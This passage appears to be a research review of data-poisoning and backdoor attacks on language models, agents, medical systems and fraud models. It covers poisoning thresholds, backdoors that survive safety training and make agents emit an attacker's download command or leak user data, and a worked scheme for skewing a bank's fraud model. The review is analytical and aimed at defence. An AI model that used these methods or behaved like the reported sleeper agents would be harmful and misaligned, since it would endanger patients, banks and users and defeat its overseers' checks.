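The best independent test of whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters comes from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) carried out 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made a software agent take a hidden extra action alongside the one the user requested. Again, the number of poisoned examples decided whether the attack worked, and their share showed no steady relationship with success. But the number needed was much higher, as no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded and success became common only from about 1,000.

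Close to that threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training statistics looked almost identical. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors began to activate without the trigger, which makes them easy to notice.

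For other behaviours, far fewer examples are enough. *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned fine-tuning data, used poison that changed a model's answers only on a particular task. With ten poisoned examples in a set of about 1,000, the attack's success rate averaged 38.8% across twelve models. Under the conditions that suited the attack best, the rate exceeded 70% on eleven of the twelve.

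These tests gave conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. The *PoisonForge* models ranged from 2 to 32 billion parameters and showed no consistent trend. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2025) tested 24 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure. Neither result suggests that size protects a model.

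### How far the figure of 250 carries

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that the International AI Safety Report cited this finding as undermining the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk of poisoning. That is a fair reading, but the finding does not show that 250 documents are enough for every attack on every model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. The experiments therefore make an attack on the training data more plausible, but they don't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model.

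Later evidence supports the objection about behaviour. Hu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. Including 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data had no effect at any of three model sizes, and including 2,500 produced the command on only 1.4% of test prompts. Each result comes from a single run.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They did not plant harmful behaviour during pretraining or test whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, and they say that more complex behaviours may require more poisoned documents. They still argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert text while the amount needed stays nearly the same. This is reasonable for simple backdoors if the pattern continues beyond 13 billion parameters and developers do not become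 more selective about their sources.

### Whether to publish the number

Publishing the result gave potential attackers a number of documents to aim for. Souly and colleagues defended publication by pointing out that the research literature already described the attacks and that their paper came with no code or data. Anthropic added that an attacker's main difficulty was already getting access to the training data, rather than the number of documents.

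The argument about access is persuasive, given how many pages an attacker might have to try. Anthropic's remark that an attacker with one page guaranteed to be in the training data could make that page longer is less certain, because none of the runs compared a few long documents with many short ones, and the Pythia experiments suggest that poisoning is less efficient when the poison is concentrated.

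Producing 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles may be easy, but getting that many into a snapshot would probably take thousands of well-timed edits. Some of the publicity made the attack sound easier than this. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* stresses that almost anyone can create poisoned content. The Independent quoted two of the researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, as writing that an attacker could produce the 250 articles without much trouble.

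Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. Developers who know that a few hundred documents might be enough have a reason to look for them, and will not rely on the size of the dataset for protection. Attackers learn how many documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish, but few of them would want that result.

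On balance, publication was probably right. But the defender has an advantage only if the developer kept the data and has some idea what to search for. A hospital or bank that rents the model can test its answers but has no dataset to search.

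## Planting forbidden actions and data theft: experiments that follow a model to deployment

If a hospital's chatbot wrote gibberish after a certain phrase, staff would notice and stop using it. A model that sent patient records to an outsider would do far more harm. An attacker who plants such a backdoor through the web needs it to survive post-training, because learning to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or use tools might overwrite it.

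### Early tests of survival

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can last. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then gave them standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on prompts designed to make it misbehave. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, warns that safety training could therefore give developers a false sense of security.

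Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which nobody can do just by publishing web pages. Zhang and seven co-authors put the poison in the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean fine-tuning and preference tuning.

The researchers tested four behaviours separately. After post-training, the models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. They also still favoured the products and false facts promoted in the poisoned data, even without a trigger. A backdoor that made a model repeat its prompt also survived, and it worked better in larger models. This is the closest of the four to data theft, because a bank's software may put confidential instructions or a customer's details into the prompt.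 But the model repeats them only to whoever is using it, so the attacker would have to be in the conversation and would get only what the software had put in the prompt.

The backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not persist. The trigger often made the answers incoherent, but no more harmful than a clean model's. Zhang's team noted that this result contradicts *Sleeper Agents*, and suggested that their models might have been too weak to learn the behaviour, since they had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset.

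Other researchers have removed backdoors with clean training. Souly and colleagues put their poisoned Pythia model through simulated safety training, and the success rate of the German backdoor fell to almost 0%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoned fine-tuning data stopped models from refusing harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and clean preference tuning then deactivated the backdoor at all three model sizes tested. Safety training may work well on this last kind of backdoor because it deals with the same harmful requests, but it has much less to do with the commands an agent runs on a computer.

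### An agent with a planted command

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published the first experiment to follow a backdoor from poisoned web text to an agent that operates a computer. The agent receives a request in ordinary English and replies with a command, a line of text that the surrounding software runs. The researchers wanted the agent to write a command that downloads and runs a program from an attacker's address. The attacker can replace the program at that address at any time, even years after the model's release, without changing the command.

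The experiments used models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb with the poisoned documents scattered at random. All the post-training data was clean. It included about 150,000 examples for fine-tuning, nearly half of them on command-line work, 9,369 pairs of answers about safety for preference tuning, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

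The experiment compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name. People working on that company's computers would type such paths in their normal work, so the attacker would not need access to the machines.

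Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an agent responded to the trigger with the command, while others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in prose. The prose documents worked far better. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the poisoned documents were prose and 3.2% when they were imitation conversations. The researchers think clean conversations during post-training can replace a habit of responding in a certain way but do not correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

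The table gives the results for the prose documents at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, after all post-training. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
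| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. They argue that a working agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This measure is reasonable for an agent that a whole company uses all day, but the single-try success rate is a better guide to the risk on any one request.

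The rare trigger also produced the command on only 10.5% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% would have produced it at least once. So an attacker could not count on repetition alone to make the rare trigger work. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent could also try an ordinary prompt injection, without poisoning anything.

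Chance had a large effect on the smaller models. With the ordinary trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The 4-billion-parameter runs were more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

### What post-training and testing missed

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more active. Before any post-training, the largest model produced the planted command on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger. The rate rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning, and was 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The initial rate was probably lower because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, which the developer's own training later taught it.

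This is the opposite of what preference tuning did in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, although both experiments drew on the same public collection of safety conversations. Those conversations deal directly with harmful requests and hardly at all with computer administration, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment also trained on tens of thousands of clean command-line examples and still kept the backdoor.

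Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. On command-line tasks, the poisoned models chose the right first word slightly more often than the clean model and matched the full command slightly less often. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on 300 ordinary command-line requests. A bank that tested such an agent on its usual work before buying it would not detect the poisoning.

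Hu and colleagues searched the agent's output for the command but did not run it. Another language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the rare one would have worked as written.

The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from the different requests the researchers used to test them. They tested the ordinary trigger on requests to set up machines or software, where downloading and running a program is a fairly natural response. They tested the rare trigger on unrelated jobs, such as checking files, and deliberately excluded any request to download or install something.

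The researchers found that the attacker's command almost disappeared when they removed the rare trigger from its test prompts, but they report no similar test of the setup requests with a different file location. Clean models never produced the command, so the poison caused it. However, the poisoned models might also produce it on setup requests unrelated to the named company, which would harm more users and make the backdoor easier to discover.

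### Half a million documents

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data takes a lot of text. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, it takes 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. That document length comes from the run with the least poison that still had an effect, where 2,500 documents made up 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005% of the data. A rate of 0.1% therefore requires 2,000 times as many documents as the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish, but only about 240 times as many tokens, because the gibberish documents were longer.

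With less poison, the backdoor nearly vanished. Hu and colleagues tested lower rates on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, in one run each:

| Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Success in any of 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Of the 1,000 prompts in the test, 14 (1.4%) produced the command at least once. The command appeared in about 22 of 32,000 tries. The same tasks without the trigger never produced it, so the effect is probably real, but it is very weak. The researchers attribute the slightly higher rate with fewer documents to chance.

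The experiments did not include a test of 2,500 documents with the ordinary trigger in the largest model, where that trigger worked best. In the two smaller models, 2,500 documents with that trigger produced no successes after post-training.

It isn't clear whether this backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. In a separate run, 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model a success rate of 20.8% with the rare trigger. The same number among 100 billion tokens gave the larger model only 0.8%. If only the number mattered, and larger models were more vulnerable, the larger model's rate should have been higher. But each figure comes from a single run, and even at the same poisoning rate, success rates in the largest model's three main runs ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

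The work an attacker faces depends heavily on whether poisoning requires a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the dataset. If 500,000 documents are enough regardless of the dataset's size, someone posting comments would have to try to post on about 12.6 million pages, on the same favourable assumptions that gave 6,300 pages for 250 documents. That is nearly a fifth of the pages that accept comments in a crawl the size of Common Crawl's from June 2026. If the share matters, poisoning 0.1% of ten trillion tokens would take 50 million documents, and there would not be enough pages that accept comments to hold them.

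Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack succeeded more often on larger models in every main comparison. If the trend continues, a much larger model might take less poison to backdoor. That is concerning, but the prediction extrapolates from three small models to systems that receive far more post-training. Many developers also train further on selected, high-quality text after the main pretraining, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that.

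### From a command to stolen records

Suppose a hospital's programmer uses a poisoned agent on a server that holds appointment records. The programmer asks it to set up some software and mentions a file location that is the trigger. The agent writes the planted command, which runs with the programmer's permissions and downloads a program. That program can read any file the programmer can read and send copies to the attacker. It could also delete records or wait to capture a password when someone types it.

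For the theft to succeed, the software must also run the backdoor's command without a person or another program stopping it, the hospital's network must allow a connection to an unfamiliar address, and the programmer's account must have access to the records. Blocking any one of these would prevent this particular theft, though the model would still be poisoned. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they run than to try to guarantee clean training data.

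The experiment ended once the agent had written the command. The agent did not download a program and had no confidential data to steal. Criminals who can run a program of their choice on someone else's computer can usually steal the data on it, so the remaining steps are not speculative in general. But the 92.7% success rate applies only to writing the command and is not the chance of losing patient data.

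The planted command was also a fixed string. The researchers do not know whether poisoned web text could plant something more flexible, such as a habit of adding subtle security flaws to the code an agent writes. That would probably be harder to plant, but it would also be harder for a bank to catch by screening commands.

### A brand preference that faded

Graf and colleagues also trained models to test whether the kind of text an attacker could post as a comment would affect them. They planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This attack is closer to advertising or propaganda than to sabotage, and it has no trigger.

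The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one company, repeatedly added 40 of them to the training data, and kept the other 20 for testing. They compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would favour each company about half the time. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and repeated the test.

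The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often poisoned models favoured the promoted company, compared with clean models of the same size. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, and the figures are averages over three pairs of companies.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
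| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Models of every size learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it during fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a remaining difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

These poisoned texts were labelled as exchanges between a user and an assistant, which real comments rarely are. Without the labels, the largest model still learned the preference during pretraining (+18.2 points), but nothing measurable remained after fine-tuning (−0.3). This experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a preference planted through unlabelled blog comments would reach users of a large chatbot.

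Before fine-tuning, a poisoning rate of 0.001% moved the largest model by 11.2 points, more than half the effect of a rate a hundred times higher. After fine-tuning, the shift was 2.3 points, about the same as at the higher rate, so adding more poison would apparently not have helped the attacker much.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The planted command was more reliable in larger models, but the planted preference faded more. The amount of poison does not explain the fading, because Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training data. At the same poisoning rate, their largest model was trained on twenty times as much poison as their smallest, yet it retained less of the preference.

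A plausible explanation is that ordinary training counteracts the planted preference but not the planted command. The web is full of clean text about Boeing and Airbus, and fine-tuning on conversations teaches a model how to answer questions, including comparisons. A larger model may learn more from the same fine-tuning. But the clean data contains neither the attacker's address nor examples in which the trigger appears without the command.

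The two experiments also measured different things. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, an attack succeeded only if the agent reproduced the attacker's address exactly, which a small model might fail to do however clean or poisoned its post-training was. They could not test this fairly before fine-tuning, because their models did not yet understand the format of a request. They suggest that success rates rose with model size because larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But larger models may instead have learned the association better during pretraining, and the results cannot separate the two explanations. Graf and colleagues measured the preference at both stages, so they could show that the decline was in survival.

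Counting any success in 32 tries also makes an attack look more successful than averaging a preference over many questions does. But this does not explain the whole difference, because the single-try rate also rose steeply with model size.

Model size is a further problem, because Graf and colleagues' largest model was smaller than the middle one in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has planted both behaviours in the same models. Zhang's team found that planted preferences lasted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of size. That team used different poisoned documents and post-training, so the fading may depend on those details. It would be rash for a hospital to assume that a very large model no longer retains false claims from its training data.

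### Poisoned fine-tuning data and altered models

An attacker who can reach a later stage of training needs far less material but a different kind of access. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes how poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's program. The outcome resembles the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but the attacker does not need a crawler to collect half a million pages. Instead, the victim has to choose the poisoned dataset or checkpoint, or the attacker has to tamper with a clean one.

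*Malice in Agentland* (2026) tested whether a backdoored AI agent would leak confidential information about its user. The backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data, a base model that already had one, or a tampered environment in which the developer collected examples of an agent at work. In all three cases, a small number of poisoned examples was enough to make the agent leak the information with a success rate above 80%. Four guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs or actions for signs of harm, failed to detect or prevent the leaks, as did a defence based on the model's weights.

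This is much stronger evidence of data theft than any pretraining experiment provides, but it applies to attackers who can do more than publish web pages. A hospital that fine-tunes an agent on examples bought from a contractor should take it seriously.

Some attacks involve no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone with a copy of a capable agent's weights could plant a short malicious instruction by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. Even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal the change. Microsoft found that leading AI agents could detect the edits because the altered weights looked abnormal. Poisoned training data might be harder to detect this way, since training usually makes small changes to many weights.

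## Simulated poisoning of medical and financial models

Most poisoning experiments so far have made models produce gibberish, switch to German, output a download command or favor Boeing. Hospitals and banks have more reason to fear false medical advice or falsified payment records, but there is little evidence on either. The best evidence for medicine is one experiment that put fake articles into pretraining data, and the best for finance is two experiments on prediction models. Much of the other writing describes hypothetical attacks.

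### Fake medical articles in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text from the web, books, scientific papers and other sources. They first considered which parts an outsider could write to. Most mentions of the medical terms they studied came from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of research papers, which they classed as stable because experts review the contents. They classed Common Crawl, which also supplied a significant number of mentions, as vulnerable, along with GitHub, online forums and YouTube subtitles. They classed Wikipedia as stable but acknowledged that a well-timed edit might still get into a snapshot.

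The attack covered general medicine, medications and neurosurgery. For each field, a commercial language model wrote 50,000 false articles, 5,000 on each targeted term, averaging 600 tokens. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100. Alber and colleagues then trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. In the poisoned models, false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training text. Even 0.5% is 157 million tokens, more than all 150,000 articles contained, so the models must have been trained on many of the articles more than once, which an outside attacker could not count on.

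To find out how little poisoned data was enough, the researchers switched to vaccine misinformation and lowered the poisoning rate to 0.001%. They also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens.

The researchers measured harm by giving each model a short opening to continue, such as the name of a vaccine followed by a word like "risks". Clinical reviewers judged hundreds of the resulting passages without knowing which model had written them. According to Kowatek's account of the study, *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, more than 10% of the passages contained wrong information at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. At 0.001%, more than 7% were harmful.

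Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the result that attracted the most attention, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The attack required only 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to write. The 4.8% is presumably in percentage points, because a relative rise that small would be almost impossible to detect in a few hundred passages. If so, the poisoning made about one more passage in every 21 harmful.

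The researchers poisoned only small models that they had trained themselves. NYU Langone, the hospital where some of them work, wrongly describes them as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The poisoned models could continue a text but had not learned to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the harm rates do not apply directly to a commercial chatbot.

### Why medical exams did not reveal the poisoning

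TechSpot reports that the poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. The benchmarks drew on licensing and entrance exams, questions about research abstracts, and two medical sections of a general knowledge test. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer choices, averaged over every ordering of those choices.

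An exam like this can easily miss poisoning. It covers all of medicine, so a model could get every question about one vaccine wrong and still score almost the same. Choosing from a list of answers is also a different task from writing a paragraph of advice. And a model with 1.3 billion parameters may do little better than guessing on licensing questions, in which case poisoning could hardly lower its score.

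Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on falsehoods about the spleen and tested it on 14,042 general questions. The model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than one that had received the same training with true statements.

Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow medical evidence, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these measures significantly reduced the harm. But the first two are weak tests, because the models had not learned to follow instructions or use supplied material, and the search returned only nine different abstracts.

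### Claims that reach anyone who asks

A medical backdoor harms only patients whose cases contain the trigger. *SCOUT* (2025), a study of defences, reports attack success rates of 95% to 100% in three small, undefended models that handled therapy diagnoses, while their overall accuracy stayed around 90%.

The vaccine misinformation had no trigger, so a parent who asked an ordinary question about a vaccine might get the false claim. The misinformation was also easier to discover than a backdoor, because a tester only had to ask about vaccines.

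Asking a model about the poisoned subject may still not reveal all the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 statements per fact. In direct comparisons with the true capital, the models preferred the false one at least 95.8% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then had a simple program choose the capital from eight cities, using only a model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. With the poisoned models, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained ones, but its overall accuracy was 3.3 to 26.4 points lower. Much of the lost accuracy came from errors with no obvious connection to the planted claim.

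Conversely, with fewer false statements, two of the models still preferred the true capital in nearly half the cases, yet some of those same facts led to wrong choices in the game. In another test, the researchers retrained a poisoned model on the truth until it preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. It then won only 10.8% of games, slightly fewer than guessing would, while a clean model given the same retraining won 88.4%. When the original poison had been added alongside true statements instead of replacing them, the model won 82.7% of games. Adding false statements in this way is closer to what someone publishing on the web could achieve.

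The tests used geography facts and large amounts of poisoned data, so the figures can't be applied to medicine. The practical worry is that a hospital might ask a model whether a drug is safe and get the right answer, but still get bad advice when the model compares treatments.

### Whether 2,000 articles would be enough

Alber and colleagues state their result as a share of the training data. Kowatek reports their estimate that the same attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles to keep the poisoning rate at 0.001%. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors, 2,000 might still be enough. Alber and colleagues did not design their experiment to test whether the share or the number matters.

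The share of poisoned text may matter more for false claims, because a larger dataset includes more text about vaccines, most of which contradicts the attacker's claims. An attack's success may therefore depend on the poisoned share of the text on its subject, which would make rarely discussed subjects the easiest targets. In The Pile, the names of specific medications were among the rarest terms the researchers counted, while depression and strokes were among the most common. An attacker might need far fewer articles to spread a falsehood about an obscure drug.

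The $5 also covers only writing the articles. Alber and colleagues put their articles directly into the training text, skipping the crawling and filtering that Graf and colleagues later measured. If a filter kept 8.7% of the articles, the rate at which one published filter kept ordinary web pages, the attacker would need about 23,000 articles and $60. Filtering would therefore add only about $55, so access is still the main obstacle.

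### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes instead of trying to clean its training data. GPT-4 breaks the model's answer into short statements that link two medical terms, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. Software then looks for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relations among 21,706 medical concepts, compiled from PubMed. The software recognises synonyms and allows for negative statements. It flags any statement it cannot match as possibly harmful.

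The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a measure called recall. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, a measure called precision. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

An F1 of 85.7% can occur even when false alarms are common, because the score ignores harmless passages that the check correctly lets through. Alber and colleagues also report that the check judged 78.1% of all passages correctly. Together these figures imply that about 70% of the test passages were harmful, and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

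A working chatbot should give far fewer harmful answers than that. If 70 answers in 1,000 were harmful and the check performed as it did in the test, it would catch 64 of them and raise about 525 false alarms. No hospital could have staff investigate that many. The check might work better if it automatically prompted the model to try again, and it does not depend on knowing what an attacker planted. But it would also flag a new treatment that the graph did not yet include.

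### Poisoned medical retrieval

A single document can have a large effect if a model reads it while answering. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models questions about medical treatments along with one web page that experts had judged either helpful or harmful. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the medical evidence on 27 neutrally worded questions.

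| Model | No document | One helpful document | One harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |

The researchers gave the page directly to the models, so the experiment did not test how hard it would be to get the page into search results. The models were also much harder to mislead when they received helpful documents alongside it, as they usually would from a decent medical library. Newer models may be more resistant.

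Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that look up similar medical images and their reports. Poisoned entries made up less than 1% of each database and reduced the performance of five models by an average of 8.78%. The models often drew on their own medical knowledge to correct crude errors, so the researchers used subtler ones that a doctor might find plausible. Three simple filters did little to stop the systems from retrieving the poisoned entries.

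### What the hospital scenarios are based on

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claims about hospitals in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system however much data it trains on, and that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice.

They reviewed 41 studies published between 2019 and 2025, many of them on standard image collections and language benchmarks, and then wrote eight hypothetical scenarios. They did not attack any system or collect new data. The figure of 6 to 12 months is their expert judgement. They rated their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three.

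Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which an insider adds about 250 altered X-rays to a collection of a million so that a model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. In another, which they rate as low-confidence and without precedent, 200 to 500 people pose as patients for more than a year and give scripted medical histories. An AI note-taker enters these histories into records that later train other models. The researchers estimate that recruiting these people would cost up to $200,000.

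Abtahi and colleagues' claim that a few hundred samples are enough to poison a model is too general. It relies partly on Souly and colleagues' work with simple backdoors, and the command that Hu and colleagues planted needed far more poisoned data. The paper is more convincing about attackers' access to training data. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators all add to this data as part of their jobs, and hospitals check for mislabelled or corrupted files, not deliberate deception. Abtahi and colleagues also propose running several different models side by side and investigating any systematic disagreement, but nobody has tested this defence in a clinic.

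### Experiments on fraud and trading models

The financial experiments concern models that predict a number or a category, not chatbots. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes a 2022 study of small neural networks that forecast stock prices and futures returns. Changing the labels (the outcomes a model learns to predict) in 10% of the samples increased losses by more than 130%.

Ten per cent is a large share of the training data to poison, and an outsider would struggle to do it. The correct label for a price forecast is what the market did next, so the attacker would have to alter the firm's own copy of the data or the feed from its supplier. Rivals could compare that copy with the public record.

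*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports an attack on a model that detects fraudulent insurance claims:

| Measure | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claims classified correctly | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Frauds caught (recall) | 88% | 47% |
| F1 score for fraud | 0.83 | 0.42 |

An insurer would probably notice a decline this steep within days, because the recall and F1 scores imply that most of the claims the poisoned model flagged were honest. The figures also imply that about 8% of claims were fraudulent in the first test and about 20% in the second, so the two results may not be comparable. They are reasonable evidence that poisoning can damage a fraud model, but weak evidence of how much damage it does.

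*When AI Meets Wall Street* also warns that attackers could hide small distortions in account balances or transaction frequencies, causing a lender to approve the wrong loans. This is plausible, but neither of the two experiments tested it, and much of the financial literature consists of similar warnings.

### A fraud model that learns from criminals' payments

Criminals contribute to the training data of card-fraud models simply by making payments. Suppose a bank retrains its model every month, labelling a payment as fraudulent if the customer disputes it within 60 days and as legitimate otherwise. Anyone with a card can then create a "legitimate" example by buying something and not disputing the payment.

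The bank's data contains ten million payments. Of these, 1,000 share a certain combination of shop type, amount and time of day, and 400 of the 1,000 were frauds. The model puts the risk of such a payment at 40%, and the bank blocks anything above 20%. A gang now makes *n* payments of the same kind with its own cards, at a shop it controls. At the next retraining, the model's estimate becomes

risk = 400 / (1,000 + n)

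With 1,500 poisoned payments, or 0.015% of the data, the estimate falls to 16% and the bank begins to approve payments it used to block. The gang gets most of the money back, so its main burdens are card fees and the trouble of opening accounts.

The gang then switches to stolen cards. The cardholders dispute the payments, and once the bank has added 126 of these frauds to the data, the estimate rises above 20% again. With a 60-day wait for disputes and monthly retraining, this correction could take about three months. A real model weighs many features at once and would not follow such a simple formula, but it would learn from the false examples in much the same way.

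The number of payments the gang needs doesn't depend on the size of the whole dataset. If the bank had 100 million payments but still only 1,000 with this combination, the gang would need no more than before. If the combination were 100 times as common, with the same proportion of frauds, the gang would need 100 times as many payments. Like the attacker who writes fake medical articles, the gang therefore does best to target something rare.

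The bank could defend itself by giving less weight to payments from new accounts and shops. It could also test each retrained model on old, confirmed frauds, and would then see the model approving cases it used to catch. This kind of correction is harder for money laundering, because everyone involved wants the payment to go through, so nobody disputes it.

### Where errors would come to light

None of these studies compares medicine with finance directly. The table is based on how such systems generally work, and of its time estimates, only the one for hospital models comes from a source.

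| System | Who can write to the data | How soon an error shows | What human review would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers medical questions | Anyone whose pages reach the training data | Perhaps never, since nobody follows up the patient | A clinician may recognise a false claim, but a patient usually can't |
| Hospital's own diagnostic model | Staff and contractors, and patients through what they tell doctors | 6 to 12 months, in Abtahi and colleagues' judgement | A missed finding, if a doctor examines the same scan independently |
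| Card-fraud model | Anyone who can make a payment | Weeks, when customers dispute payments | Mostly false alarms, because investigators rarely see approved payments |
| Lending model | Applicants, brokers and staff | Months or years, when borrowers default | Errors in the borderline cases that staff review |
| Trading model | Staff and data suppliers | Minutes to days, as losses | Few individual trades, though loss limits can stop the model |

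Banks generally detect a poisoned model sooner than hospitals do, because its errors lose someone money and leave a record. But outsiders add to banks' data throughout the day, and regular retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the model. Fewer outsiders write directly to hospital records, but it is hard to tell whether a patient got worse because of a model's bad advice or would have got worse anyway.

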